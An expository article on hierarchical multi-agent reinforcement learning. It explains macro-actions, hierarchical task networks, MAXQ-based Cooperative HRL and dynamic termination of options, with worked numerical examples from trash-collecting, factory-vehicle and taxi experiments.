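# Hierarchical task networks and macro-actions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

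## Macro-actions, task networks and teams: the basic concepts

In hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team of agents learns to make decisions at different time scales. An agent is a program that chooses actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Some agents, or some layers within each agent, make decisions that hold for many time steps, while others act at every step. The structure for the longer decisions comes from two research traditions. Reinforcement learning contributed the macro-action, a course of behavior that runs until it finishes. Automated planning, the field that computes plans from a description of what each action does, contributed the hierarchical task network (HTN), a set of tasks with rules for breaking large tasks into smaller ones.

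A parcel company with one dispatcher and two drivers illustrates most of the vocabulary. The dispatcher picks errands, such as taking a parcel to the airport, and the drivers choose turns at junctions. A turn is a primitive action, which takes exactly one time step. An errand is a macro-action, which takes as many steps as the route and traffic require. The dispatcher is the manager, who sets goals that last many steps, and the drivers are workers, who act to meet those goals. In systems built on language models, the manager is usually called a planner or orchestrator. The drivers could also choose their own errands without a dispatcher, in which case each agent would contain both the manager and worker layers.

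Hierarchy is attractive mainly because it reduces the number of decisions the higher layer must make. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) gives the example of a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds. A 30-second mission requires 1,000 primitive decisions, but a higher layer that chooses every three seconds makes only ten. The low-level flight control must still be learned, and Bista warns that a hierarchy with badly chosen subgoals can learn more slowly than an agent with no hierarchy.

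### What a macro-action consists of

The standard model of a single learning agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. Time is divided into equal steps and every action lasts one step, so the model cannot represent a longer activity such as "drive to the airport" as a single action.

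Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the option as a minimal extension of the Markov decision process (MDP) framework to allow actions that last several steps. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy that picks primitive actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops on arriving there. For example, the option "take parcel 7 to the airport" may start only when parcel 7 is in the van. Its policy picks a turn at every junction. Its probability of stopping is 1 at the airport, 0 on an open road, and perhaps something in between at a junction where the police have closed the way ahead.

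Some useful stopping rules, such as "give up after twenty steps", depend on how long the errand has been running, which can't be determined from the van's present location. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose policy and termination depend on everything that has happened since the option began. Designers often simplify options by dropping the starting condition. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes the common assumption that an option may start in any state.

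A primitive action also fits the definition, as an option that always stops after one step. Sutton and colleagues had previously used "macro-action", among other names, but switched to "option" because they wanted a word that covered both one-step and longer actions. Multi-agent research largely kept "macro-action". Below, both terms mean the same three-part object.

### Learning when decisions differ in length

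An agent that chooses among macro-actions makes decisions at irregular intervals. A semi-Markov decision process models this by allowing the time between decisions to vary. Sutton and colleagues proved that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process. Current work, such as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), still builds on the same definition.

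The practical payoff is a learning rule that changes very little. Ordinary Q-learning, the best-known method for learning from trial and error, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much future reward action a will bring in state s. After each step it moves that estimate toward a target: the reward just received, plus the value of the best action in the next state, multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a macro-action o that ran for k steps and ended in state s′, the rule becomes

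Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

where r is the discounted sum of all the rewards collected along the way, the maximum runs over the macro-actions o′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed target, r plus the discounted future value, is the semi-Markov backup.

Suppose an errand lasts three steps. The first two cost fuel and earn −1 each, and the third delivers the parcel and earns 10. With γ = 0.9 the errand itself earns

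−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2

If the best next errand is worth 20, discounting it over three steps gives 0.9³ × 20 = 14.58, and the target is 6.2 + 14.58 = 20.78. With an old estimate of 18 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is 18.278. A learner that discounted only once, as though the errand had taken a single step, would compute a target of 6.2 + 0.9 × 20 = 24.2. This error grows with the length of the errand, so the learner would come to prefer slow errands even when they were no better.

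Sutton and colleagues tested the idea on a small map of four rooms joined by hallways, where each attempted move goes in the intended direction two-thirds of the time. They defined eight options in advance, two per room, each leading to one of that room's two exits, and computed the value of every cell by repeated sweeps over the map. Correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per sweep with single-cell moves, but room by room with the hallway options, so two sweeps were enough to find a complete optimal plan.

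The goal in that run was a hallway cell, which strongly favors hallway options. With the goal in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the task, because they never stop inside a room. In a learning experiment with that goal, the learner restricted to hallway options ended up performing worse than the learners that could also take single steps. For every team in this literature, too, the best plan over a fixed set of macro-actions can fall short of the best plan over primitive actions. Adding macro-actions does not always help, because a larger set takes longer to search, and Sutton and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra options slowed planning.

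### What a task network consists of

An HTN planner begins with one large task and breaks it down. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, use package delivery between two cities as their example. The task is transferPackage(pkg1, locA, locB). No single action accomplishes it, so it is a compound task. A method, which is a rule for replacing a compound task with subtasks, turns it into

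1. truckTransport(pkg1, locA, airportA)
2. airplaneTransport(pkg1, airportA, airportB)
3. truckTransport(pkg1, airportB, locB)

These legs are also compound tasks, and further methods break them down until only primitive tasks remain. For example, the primitive task loadTruck(pkg1, truck1, locA) puts the package on a truck. Each primitive task has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before an agent can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it changes.

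*Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues, 2026) defines these concepts formally. A task network has a finite set of tasks, a set of constraints on which tasks come before others, and a labeling that gives each task its name. A method pairs a compound task with the network that replaces it. The planner starts from one compound task and an initial state, and may change the network only by applying methods. A network solves the problem when it contains only primitive tasks, when it can be derived from the starting task by applying methods, and when every sequence of its tasks that respects the ordering constraints is executable from the initial state and reaches the goal, if the problem has one.

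The ordering constraints determine how much of a plan a team can do at the same time. The parcel must reach the airport before it flies, but two parcels for different cities need no ordering between them. Togarepi and colleagues give the example of a firefighting plan that sends out a ground crew before a helicopter, although neither needs to wait for the other. They took finished HTN plans and deleted every ordering constraint that neither a method nor the logic of the actions required. Over 71 benchmark problems, their more thorough procedure removed about 10% of the constraints and shortened the longest chain of sequential actions by about 11%. In one of the five domains it could remove nothing. The gain is modest partly because the procedure has to keep any order that a method imposes, so a method written for one truck can still delay a whole fleet.

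Macro-actions and task networks both add structure above the primitive actions and are easily confused. A task network specifies which ways of decomposing a task, such as a delivery, are legitimate. In the basic formalism, driving a truck to the airport is simply a task with known effects, so the network does not specify how to steer, how long the drive takes, or what to do at a closed road. A macro-action specifies how one piece of work runs from state to state and when it ends, but not how a delivery may be divided into pieces. The two therefore combine well, since a task network can define the available subtasks and reinforcement learning can learn how to carry out each one and which to choose.

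One limit of the combination comes from its methods, which *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes as "predefined decompositions". A team that can act only through these methods cannot discover a division of labor that their author left out. Xu and Muñoz-Avila's planner partly relaxes this limit. When it reaches a compound task that no method covers, it queries a language model for a decomposition, checks the answer against the stated preconditions and effects, and stores it as a new method if it works.

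### Teams whose members see only part of the world

The dispatcher's two drivers have the same goal, but neither can see the other's street. The standard model for this situation is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines it as a model in which all agents act at every step, their combined action determines the next state, each agent then receives its own partial observation, and the team receives one shared reward. Each agent must choose its actions using only its own history of actions and observations. The MacDec-POMDP extends this model to macro-actions.

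Finding an optimal solution is infeasible for all but tiny problems. Amato counts the possible joint policies for four agents, each with four actions and five possible observations, over ten steps, and gets a number with more than 23 million digits. With three decisions instead of ten, the same formula gives a number of about 300 digits. Practical methods never enumerate policies, so the count overstates the difficulty they face, but it shows why a team gains even more than a single agent from making fewer decisions.

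Most methods ease the problem by separating learning from acting. In centralized training with decentralized execution, the agents learn with access to the whole team's information, typically in a simulator, and then act on local information only. During training, the two drivers' learning algorithm may use both vans' positions, both policies and the true state of the traffic, but on the road each driver has only the view through the windshield. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined the term, and takes it to cover any information or coordination that is available during learning but not during execution. By that standard, execution is not decentralized if a dispatcher watches every van during the working day, however the team trained.

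If each driver runs Q-learning and treats the other as part of the traffic, the traffic keeps changing because the other driver is also learning. For example, if both drivers learn that the airport road is always clear, both take it and it is no longer clear. This instability, which a learner faces when the other agents or layers it depends on are also changing, is called non-stationarity. Amato notes that independent Q-learning may fail to converge for this reason. A hierarchy adds a vertical form of the problem. "Send van 2 to the station" is a poor choice while driver 2 still gets lost but a good one a week later, so the dispatcher's early estimates become outdated even though the city has not changed. Macro-actions that a designer writes in advance and then freezes avoid the vertical form, but they never improve.

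### When macro-actions end at different times

In a Dec-POMDP, all agents act at the same time steps. Macro-actions can last different numbers of steps, so agents may finish them at different times. Suppose that at time 0 agent 1 begins a macro-action that lasts four steps and agent 2 begins one that lasts two. Together these form a joint macro-action, the combination of macro-actions that all agents are executing at a given moment. At time 2, agent 2 has finished and agent 1 is halfway through. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan (2004), in *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the three usual rules for what happens next.

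| Rule | Time 2: agent 2 finishes | Time 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Agent 1 breaks off its errand, and both agents choose again | Depends on what they chose at time 2 |
| All | Agent 2 idles | Agent 1 finishes, and both agents choose again |
| Continue | Agent 2 alone chooses again, while agent 1 drives on | Agent 1 finishes and chooses again |

The termination rule is part of the problem the team has to solve, because it determines how long a joint macro-action lasts. The same pair of errands lasts two steps under "any" and four under "all", so the backup discounts the future by 0.81 under "any" and 0.6561 under "all". The "all" rule wastes two steps of agent 2's time, while "any" interrupts agent 1, which must then make a new decision even if it continues the same errand. Mahadevan, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues argue in *Hierarchical Approaches to Concurrency, Multiagency, and Partial Observability*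 that frequent interruption can allow better plans but slow learning.

Under both "any" and "all", every agent decides at the same moment, which requires a central mechanism to synchronize them. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan adopted "continue" because it needs no such mechanism. Its decisions are asynchronous: agents decide at different times because their macro-actions end at different times.

The drawback is that agent 2, at time 2, chooses an errand to pair with one that agent 1 has already started. It matters a good deal whether agent 1 is two steps from the airport or has just left the depot, and agent 2 can't tell which from the name of agent 1's errand alone. Amato makes the general point that algorithms for asynchronous macro-actions must account, explicitly or implicitly, for how far along the other agents are.

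### Who earned the reward

Credit assignment is the problem of working out what earned a reward. In a hierarchical team that uses macro-actions, this means working out which step, which agent and which layer of the hierarchy earned it.

In the worked example above, the semi-Markov backup assigned 6.2 to the errand as a whole. This simplifies the dispatcher's problem, since it needs only one number for its one decision. But that number doesn't show which of the driver's three turns was the good one, so the driver has to learn that step by step.

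Assigning credit among agents is harder, and harder still when their macro-actions end at different times. In the timeline under the "continue" rule, if agent 2's delivery at time 2 earns the team a shared reward of 10, and there is no other reward in the first four steps, agent 1 receives that reward in the middle of its own errand. At time 4, the discounted return for agent 1's errand is 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0 + 0 = 9. The return would have been the same if agent 1 had spent those four steps driving around the block, and plain semi-Markov learning would then have raised its estimate for doing that. The longer a macro-action runs, the more of the teammates' rewards are included in its return.

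When a manager and a worker share a reward, a low reward can result from either one's mistake. If a parcel arrives late, the dispatcher may have sent the van across town at rush hour, or the driver may have taken the wrong exit. A common remedy is to give the worker an intrinsic reward, which comes from the designer or a higher layer rather than from the environment. Bista gives a typical form, the negative of the distance between the worker's position and the goal. The driver is then rewarded for getting closer to the assigned address, regardless of the team's reward. If the driver promptly reaches a useless address, the driver gets the full intrinsic reward while the team gets nothing, and the low team reward is correctly attributed to the dispatcher's choice.

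The remedy fails when the manager sets an impossible goal. The worker is penalized for missing it, and the manager may learn to compensate in odd ways, such as naming a destination two streets too far because the van always stops short. Bista advises separately measuring how often the worker reaches its goals before attributing failures to the manager.

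## Trash-collecting robots and factory vehicles that coordinate only on subtasks

Two robots that share a building usually need to know which subtask the other has taken on, but seldom which way it is turning. Cooperative HRL (hierarchical reinforcement learning) is an algorithm based on that observation. Makar, Mahadevan and Ghavamzadeh (2001) presented the first version in a conference paper, *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two technical reports followed, and Ghavamzadeh, Mahadevan and Makar (2006) then gave the fullest account in *Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

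### From the whole job down to a single move

Their running example is a simulated office with three rooms and a corridor. One trash can, T1, stands in Room 1 and another, T2, in Room 2. All trash has to end up at the Dump in Room 3. Two robots, A1 and A2, share the job, which the designer breaks down in a task graph:

- The root is the whole job. Its subtasks are "collect trash at T1" and "collect trash at T2".
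- "Collect trash at T1" uses "navigate to T1", "navigate to Dump" and the primitive actions Pick and Put.
- "Navigate to T1" uses the primitive actions "find wall", "align with wall" and "follow wall".

A robot executes the graph like nested subroutines. A1's root policy picks "collect trash at T1", whose policy picks "navigate to T1", whose policy picks "find wall", and the robot moves. Control returns to "navigate to T1" after each move, to "collect trash at T1" when the robot reaches the can, and to the root only when the trash is in the Dump.

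Each subtask above the primitive moves is a macro-action. The designer writes its starting and ending conditions, and the robot learns its policy. The graph is looser than an HTN method because it lists the subtasks that "collect trash at T1" may use without ordering them, so the robot has to learn that Pick comes before the trip to the Dump.

The graph also lets each subtask use a smaller description of the world. Whether T2 is full doesn't affect how to drive to the Dump, so "navigate to Dump" can leave it out. Both collection subtasks use "navigate to Dump", so the robot needs to learn that route only once.

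### How MAXQ divides a value among layers

Cooperative HRL extends MAXQ, a method for a single agent that Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, developed. MAXQ splits the value of choosing a subtask into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the parent subtask and a is the child it picks in state s. V(a, s) is the expected reward while the child runs. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the expected reward from the moment the child ends until the parent ends, discounted back to when the child began. If the child is a primitive action, V is its expected one-step reward. Otherwise V is the Q-value of the child's own choice, which splits in the same way at each level down the graph.

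Suppose one robot works alone and loses a point for every step until both loads are in the Dump, with no discounting. T1 is three steps away, and the Dump is six steps from T1 and seven from T2. The reward and the distances are invented. Pick and Put take one step each. The robot is about to start on T1 with "find wall".

| Layer | Stored number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Find wall | V = −1 | The first move |
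| Navigate to T1 | C = −2 | The rest of the way to T1 |
| Collect trash at T1 | C = −8 | Pick, six steps to the Dump, Put |
| Root | C = −16 | The round trip for T2's load |

Navigating to T1 has a value of −1 − 2 = −3, and collecting its trash has a value of −3 − 8 = −11. The root's Q-value for starting with T1 is −11 − 16 = −27, and its magnitude is the length of the whole job.

This is also how MAXQ assigns credit between layers. When child a ends in state s′ after N steps, the parent updates its completion estimate with

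C(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C(i, s, a) + α γᴺ [ C(i, s′, a*) + V(a*, s′) ]

where a* is the best next child. Unlike the semi-Markov backup, this target leaves out r, because the reward collected during the child's run belongs to the child's V. The parent learns only about what comes afterwards. The robot also applies the update to every state it passed through while the child ran, so an eleven-step errand yields eleven corrections to the root's table.

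The split reduces the instability of training a manager while its workers are still learning. If the robot finds a two-step route to T1, the root's value changes from −27 to −26 immediately, because the algorithm recomputes V from the layers below. A shorter route to the Dump takes longer to affect the root's value, because the route's length is included in the stored values −8 and −16.

### Joint values at the top, private values below

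In Cooperative HRL the designer marks some subtasks as cooperative, meaning those where coordination makes a large difference to the team. In the trash task only the root is cooperative. There, each robot's completion function also depends on the subtask its teammate is doing. For A1, when A2 is collecting from T2,

Q¹(root, s, collect T2, collect T1) = V¹(collect T1, s) + C¹(root, s, collect T2, collect T1)

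with the teammate's subtask listed before A1's own. Everywhere below the root, A1 learns as though it were alone.

With the invented numbers, suppose A2 is collecting from T2 and will finish two steps after A1 would finish with T1. Then C¹ is −2 and choosing T1 has a value of −13. Suppose instead that A2 is heading for T1. If A1 goes there too, T2's trash still has to be collected afterwards, and C¹ might be −12, for a total of −23. Going to T2, eight steps away, takes 17 steps and leaves nothing to do, for a total of −17. So A1 should pick whichever can A2 has not taken, and it can learn this without modeling A2's steering.

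The robots use the "continue" rule. A robot needs to know its teammate's current subtask to choose its own next one, so each robot announces a subtask when it starts it, but doesn't share its position or how much of the subtask remains. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this an approximation and argue that knowing a teammate's subtask gives a rough idea of its state.

The formula's second approximation is that V¹(collect T1, s) does not depend on A2. Ghavamzadeh, Mahadevan and Makar (2003) describe this independence as a heuristic in *Extending Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time, Average-Reward, and Multi-Agent Models*. If two robots get in each other's way during a subtask, the lost reward goes into V, which averages over everything the teammate might have been doing. Part of the loss still reaches the joint table through the discount. With γ = 0.99 and 20 points to come,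 a ten-step subtask gives a completion value of 0.99¹⁰ × 20 = 18.1, but if a queue stretches it to thirty steps, the value is 14.8. A robot can therefore learn from the joint table to avoid duplicating a teammate's subtask, because duplicated subtasks take longer.

Credit assignment among agents gets less attention than credit assignment among layers of the hierarchy. The value of a primitive action is a running average of the reward the agent receives when it takes that action, so a shared reward for a teammate's delivery can be credited to an unrelated move.

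### How many table entries this saves

In the trash task, a robot has 124 distinguishable combinations of position and heading. Each of the two loads can be in its can, in the Dump or on either robot, so two robots and two loads have 124 × 124 × 4 × 4 = 246,016 joint states. With about a dozen movement behaviors per robot, a table over joint primitive moves would need about 246,016 × 144, or 35 million, entries. A1's root table covers only A1's position and heading, the locations of the loads and the four combinations of subtasks, so it has at most 124 × 16 × 4 = 7,936 entries.

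The taxi task, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues used for their later experiments on communication, allows a more exact count. Two taxis serve four stations on a five-by-five grid, and the full state space has 4 million states. With ten primitive actions, one flat table has 40 million entries. (The 2004 report puts it at 2.56 billion, because it counted "the taxi is full" and "the passenger's destination" as separate variables.) A table over both taxis' moves together would have 400 million. The hierarchical learners need far fewer:

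| Learner | Values per taxi | Values for both taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish hierarchical learner | 135,895 | 271,790 |
| Cooperative HRL | 729,815 | 1,459,630 |
| Cooperative HRL with paid communication | 934,615 | 1,869,230 |

The first two rows differ by exactly the amount the method should produce. Each taxi has six subtasks at the top level, so taking the teammate into account should make the root's table six times larger and leave the other tables unchanged. Solving for the two parts gives 118,784 entries at the root and 17,111 below it.

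In the factory task described below, though, the savings come from having fewer states rather than fewer joint choices. Each vehicle picks among eight subtasks but has only seven primitive actions in its task graph, so three teammates can be in 512 combinations of subtasks but only 343 combinations of moves. The flat description has about a billion states, even counting the position and load of only one of the four vehicles. "Deliver material to station 1" needs 7,200 states, "deliver assembly from station 1" needs 3,600, and a navigation subtask needs 100.

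### The trash and factory experiments

In the trash task, robot A1 learned to collect only from can T1 and robot A2 only from can T2. Averaged over ten runs, the pair needed far fewer steps than one robot working alone. This is weak evidence for coordination, since two robots with two cans would probably beat one robot even if they coordinated badly. The factory task is a better test because it includes a team that does not coordinate.

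Four automated guided vehicles move parts between a warehouse and four machines along one-way tracks. Parts of four types arrive about every four seconds, and the machines take 15 to 30 seconds on average to assemble them. Each station holds at most three parts waiting to go in and three waiting to come out. The vehicles choose among eight subtasks, which are delivering material to each machine and bringing the finished assembly back from each. The performance measure is throughput, the number of finished assemblies unloaded per unit of time.

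In MAXQ, a subtask ends when the world reaches a certain state. But in a factory where parts keep arriving and other vehicles keep moving them, the state after a delivery can look the same as the state before it. In their 2003 report, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues therefore end a subtask when the vehicle itself causes a particular event, such as unloading material 1 at machine 1.

They ran each comparison five times and averaged the results:

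- **Selfish hierarchical learners.** Four vehicles used the same task graph but ignored each other. They learned slightly faster at first and then settled at a lower throughput than the cooperative team. Two or more vehicles would pick the same delivery, the first would complete it, and the others would wait for space at the station. The gap widened when each primitive action took two seconds, about a tenth of the assembly time, instead of a thousandth of a second.
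- **One hierarchical learner.** A single vehicle with the task graph had a lower throughput than the cooperative team.
- **Flat Q-learning.** A single vehicle with no hierarchy had reached a throughput of only 0.07 after 70,000 simulated seconds, against 2.6 for a single vehicle with the hierarchy.
- **Industrial dispatch rules.** The cooperative team beat three rules in common use: serve requests in order of arrival, go to the longest queue, and go to the nearest station.

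The comparison with the flat learner shows the largest difference, but it involves one vehicle on each side, so it measures the contribution of the task graph, not cooperation. The flat run also allowed only one part in each buffer. The comparison with the selfish vehicles isolates cooperation best, because those four vehicles had the same task graph and lacked only the joint values. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report this comparison as learning curves without tabulating the final throughputs, so the size of the benefit is hard to state exactly.

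The researchers also tested whether vehicles should coordinate on driving by making the navigation subtasks cooperative, so that each vehicle's navigation values depended on its teammates' moves. With three moves and three teammates, this made each navigation table 27 times larger. Learning became considerably slower and throughput did not improve. They attribute this partly to the one-way tracks, which leave vehicles little to coordinate. Coordinating on driving could well help on a floor with two-way traffic.

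For this task, the 2003 report also compares discounting later rewards with maximizing the average reward per unit of time. The discounted version learned a little faster at first, but the average-reward version ended with higher throughput. That makes sense for a factory that never stops, where a delivery an hour from now is worth as much as one now.

### Paying to find out what a teammate is doing

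Cooperative HRL assumes that messages carry no penalty, arrive instantly and are never lost. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan's *Learning to Communicate and Act using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* drops the first assumption by letting agents choose whether to communicate and penalizing them when they do. Its algorithm, COM-Cooperative HRL, adds a layer under each cooperative subtask with two options, "communicate" and "not-communicate", which both lead to the same subtasks.

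When taxi T1 drops off a passenger and has to choose its next job, it first compares the learned values of communicating and not communicating. If it communicates, it incurs a penalty, asks every teammate for its current subtask, and picks its own from a joint table. If it doesn't, it picks from a table that leaves the teammates out. Communicating receives credit like any other choice. In the 2006 version, the taxi updates the value of communicating when the chosen subtask ends, using all the reward collected during that subtask and the penalty for asking.

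An agent always asks either all its teammates or none of them. If it could choose whom to ask, each agent in a team of n would have 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible sets of teammates to ask, which is 7 in a team of four and 511 in a team of ten. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan suggest grouping teammates by role to reduce this number.

In the taxi experiment, passengers appear at random at the four stations, each wanting to go to another station. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan measured deliveries per 5,000 steps and the average wait. When communication carried no penalty, COM-Cooperative HRL eventually matched Cooperative HRL, though it learned more slowly because it had more values to learn. Both beat the selfish taxis, which sometimes drove to the same station, so one left without a passenger.

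Coordination mattered more when there were few passengers. When passengers arrived frequently, a second taxi reaching the same station would often find a new passenger there, so the duplicated trip was not wasted.

The researchers then raised the penalty for asking from 0 to 1, 5 and 10. As the penalty rose, throughput and waiting time moved closer to those of the selfish taxis. They conclude that the taxis learned not to communicate when the penalty was high. This is plausible, but they inferred it from performance and do not report how many messages the taxis sent. They ran this test with a passenger arriving every five steps, the busiest of their three settings. By their account, coordination helps least in this setting, so taxis with fewer passengers would probably keep asking at higher penalties. They also do not list the reward for a delivery, so it is unclear how severe a penalty of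 10 is. In Dietterich's original single-taxi task, a delivery earns 20 points and each step loses 1.

Agents might also infer their teammates' subtasks by watching them instead of communicating, as soccer players often work out what a teammate is doing from how that teammate has been moving. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues propose combining their method with algorithms that recognize subtasks from observations, but they did not test this.

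### What the hierarchy rules out

All of these results depend on a person writing the task graph and choosing which subtasks are cooperative. Every agent gets the same graph, so the method does not cover a team such as one forklift and three carts. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues consider writing a graph by hand manageable for many problems, but they list learning the graph, and learning when and with whom to cooperate, as open problems.

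A poorly chosen graph can exclude good plans. The lone robot needed 27 steps to empty both cans. If it could carry two loads and T2 were five steps from T1, it could pick up both loads and make one trip to the Dump, taking 19 steps. Learning cannot find that plan within this graph, because "collect trash at T1" ends only after the trash is in the Dump. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best one that the graph allows, and here it takes eight more steps than the best policy overall.

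MAXQ can fall short even of that, because it aims for a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask is solved as well as possible given how its children behave, regardless of what the parent needs next. Dietterich illustrates the difference with a shopping trip for milk and film. The best way to complete the subtask "buy milk" is to go to the nearest store. A more distant store that also sells film might be better for the whole trip, but going there makes the milk subtask take longer.

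Suppose you need milk and film. The milk store is two minutes east of home, and the film store, which also stocks milk, is five minutes west. The recursively optimal trip stops at the milk store and then the film store, which takes 2 + 7 + 5 = 14 minutes. The hierarchically optimal trip goes only to the film store and takes 10. A team has the same problem whenever one robot's shortest route blocks another robot.

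The designer can correct this with a pseudo-reward, an intrinsic reward for ending a subtask in one state rather than another, such as a bonus for finishing "buy milk" at the film store. MAXQ keeps two completion functions. One includes the pseudo-reward and guides the subtask's own choices, and the other leaves it out and supplies the values the parent uses, so the bonus never inflates the parent's estimates. But the designer has to know in advance which endings are good. The algorithm Ghavamzadeh and colleagues published in 2006 keeps only one completion function, so it doesn't have this correction built in.

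Dietterich proved that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy for a single agent. There is no corresponding proof for Cooperative HRL, where the teammates are learning too, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues leave open which kinds of team problems it solves well. Their experiments suggest that it works best when agents rarely interact at the lower levels of the hierarchy, as with two trash robots that seldom need the same door at the same time. They contrast this with ten robots all trying to leave a small room at once. Those robots would need joint values for individual moves, and probably one another's positions as well, which would bring back most of the table entries that the hierarchy had eliminated.

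## Agents that may abandon a macro-action early

Under Cooperative HRL, a vehicle announces a subtask and then finishes it, whatever happens in the meantime. *Multi-agent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Termination* (Han, Böhmer and colleagues, 2019) shows the drawback with two taxis. Taxi A is driving to passenger R when taxi B, which has just finished a pickup, also turns toward R and will get there first. Taxi A can't choose another passenger until its macro-action ends, so it keeps driving toward R even though taxi B will already have picked R up.

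The obvious fix is to let every agent reconsider at every step. *Discovering Temporal Structure* explains that, if the options themselves don't change, a single agent that drops an option whenever continuing it is worth less than choosing again does at least as well as one that always finishes. Han and colleagues also found that their taxis earned more when they cut options short after fewer steps.

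Abandoning a macro-action early can mislead teammates who planned around its announcement. If B heads for passenger P because A announced R, and A then switches to P, B has acted on outdated information. An agent that keeps to its announced option is predictable but slow to react to new information, while one that constantly reconsiders reacts quickly but makes its announcements nearly useless.

The timing of the announcements makes this worse. Each agent broadcasts its new option after switching, so its teammates find out one step late. An agent therefore chooses based on what its teammates were doing a step ago, which is accurate only if none of them is switching at that moment.

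### Stopping as a choice with a price

Han and colleagues add one item, T for "terminate", to each agent's list of options, and put a price δ on choosing it. For an agent running option o, the dynamic-termination Bellman equation is

Q(s, w, o) = E[ r + γ max( Q(s′, w′, o), Q(s′, w′, T) ) ]

Q(s, w, T) = max Q(s, w, o′) − δ

Here w lists the options teammates were last known to be running, s′ and w′ are the state and the list one step later, and the maximum in the second line runs over the ordinary options o′. The first line is the value of carrying on for one step and then choosing again between carrying on and stopping. The second line is the value of stopping now, which equals the value of the best available option minus δ. The agent therefore abandons its option only if another one is better by more than δ.

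In their taxi task, a pickup earns 1 point and each step loses 0.01. Suppose taxi A is heading for passenger R, eight steps ahead, when a new passenger P appears three steps behind it. If we count only the next pickup and ignore discounting, continuing to R is worth 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, and turning back for P is worth 1 − 0.03 = 0.97.

- With δ = 0.02, stopping is worth 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95, so A turns around. (Carrying on is actually worth 0.93, because A could still turn around one step later, but stopping now is better.)
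- With δ = 0.1, stopping is worth 0.97 − 0.1 = 0.87, so A carries on to R.

If A instead learns that B has already picked up R, continuing to drive there brings no reward, so A turns toward P under either value of the switching penalty δ. The penalty stops A from switching for small improvements but not for large ones. It is crude, though, because δ is the same whether or not any teammate was relying on A's announcement.

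The equation also assigns credit at every step, without waiting for an option to end. After each move, the learner updates every option that would have made the same move, so the agent learns about every destination to the north from a single step north. The design of the tasks mostly determines how credit is divided among agents, since each taxi earns the points for its own pickups.

### How much the price helped

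Han and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds. In the taxi task, agents collect randomly placed passengers. In the pursuit task, two or three agents must surround a prey together, and each participating agent earns a point. Each option takes an agent to one of a set of landmark cells. A passenger may stand between landmarks, so an agent often has to leave one option partway and start another to reach the passenger. All the agents share one neural network, and each runs it separately to make its own choices.

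The experiments compared dynamic termination with agents that never stop an option early and with "greedy" agents that choose again at every step. To measure flexibility, they placed a new passenger near a lone taxi and counted how often the taxi changed its option on the next step. Dynamic taxis did so 63% of the time, greedy taxis 77%, and taxis that never stop early 3%. In the multi-agent task, the probability of changing options was 24% for dynamic taxis, 60% for greedy taxis and 11% for those that never stop early. Dynamic taxis changed less often when they were far from any passenger (17%) than when they were close to one (28%). Compared with greedy taxis, dynamic taxis were a little less flexible but much more predictable.

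The table gives average rewards after training for three of the eight settings, with δ = 0.1 for dynamic termination.

| Agents | Taxi: 5 taxis, 10 passengers, 25×25 grid | Pursuit: 2 needed per catch, 10 agents, 19×19 grid | Pursuit: 3 needed per catch, 3 agents, 16×16 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic termination | 5.75 | 12.50 | 10.38 |
| Greedy | 3.23 | 4.65 | 6.40 |
| Never stop early | −0.94 | −1.42 | 5.20 |
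| Dynamic, no broadcasts | 5.09 | −0.84 | −0.59 |
| Greedy, no broadcasts | 2.79 | −1.64 | −0.42 |

Dynamic termination had the highest reward in all eight settings. With δ = 0 it scored about the same as the greedy agents, as expected, since being able to stop without a penalty amounts to choosing again at every step. Agents that never stop early did poorly partly because of the landmarks. They can't make the mid-course corrections needed to reach a passenger, and they did much better in the last column, where agents could catch a prey from two cells away.

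In pursuit, agents without broadcasts didn't know each other's options and failed whatever their stopping rule, which supports the argument about predictability. In the taxi task, however, the penalty for stopping early raised the reward from 2.79 to 5.09 without broadcasts, and adding them raised it only to 5.75, so most of the benefit there can't have come from making announcements reliable.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that commitment matters only because others depend on it. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, proves a version of that view for an agent whose plan breaks midway. The model penalizes each changed action by a fixed amount, because other agents and human supervisors have relied on the plan. If computing a new plan carries no penalty, their reliance is the only reason to keep the old plan when a new one is better.

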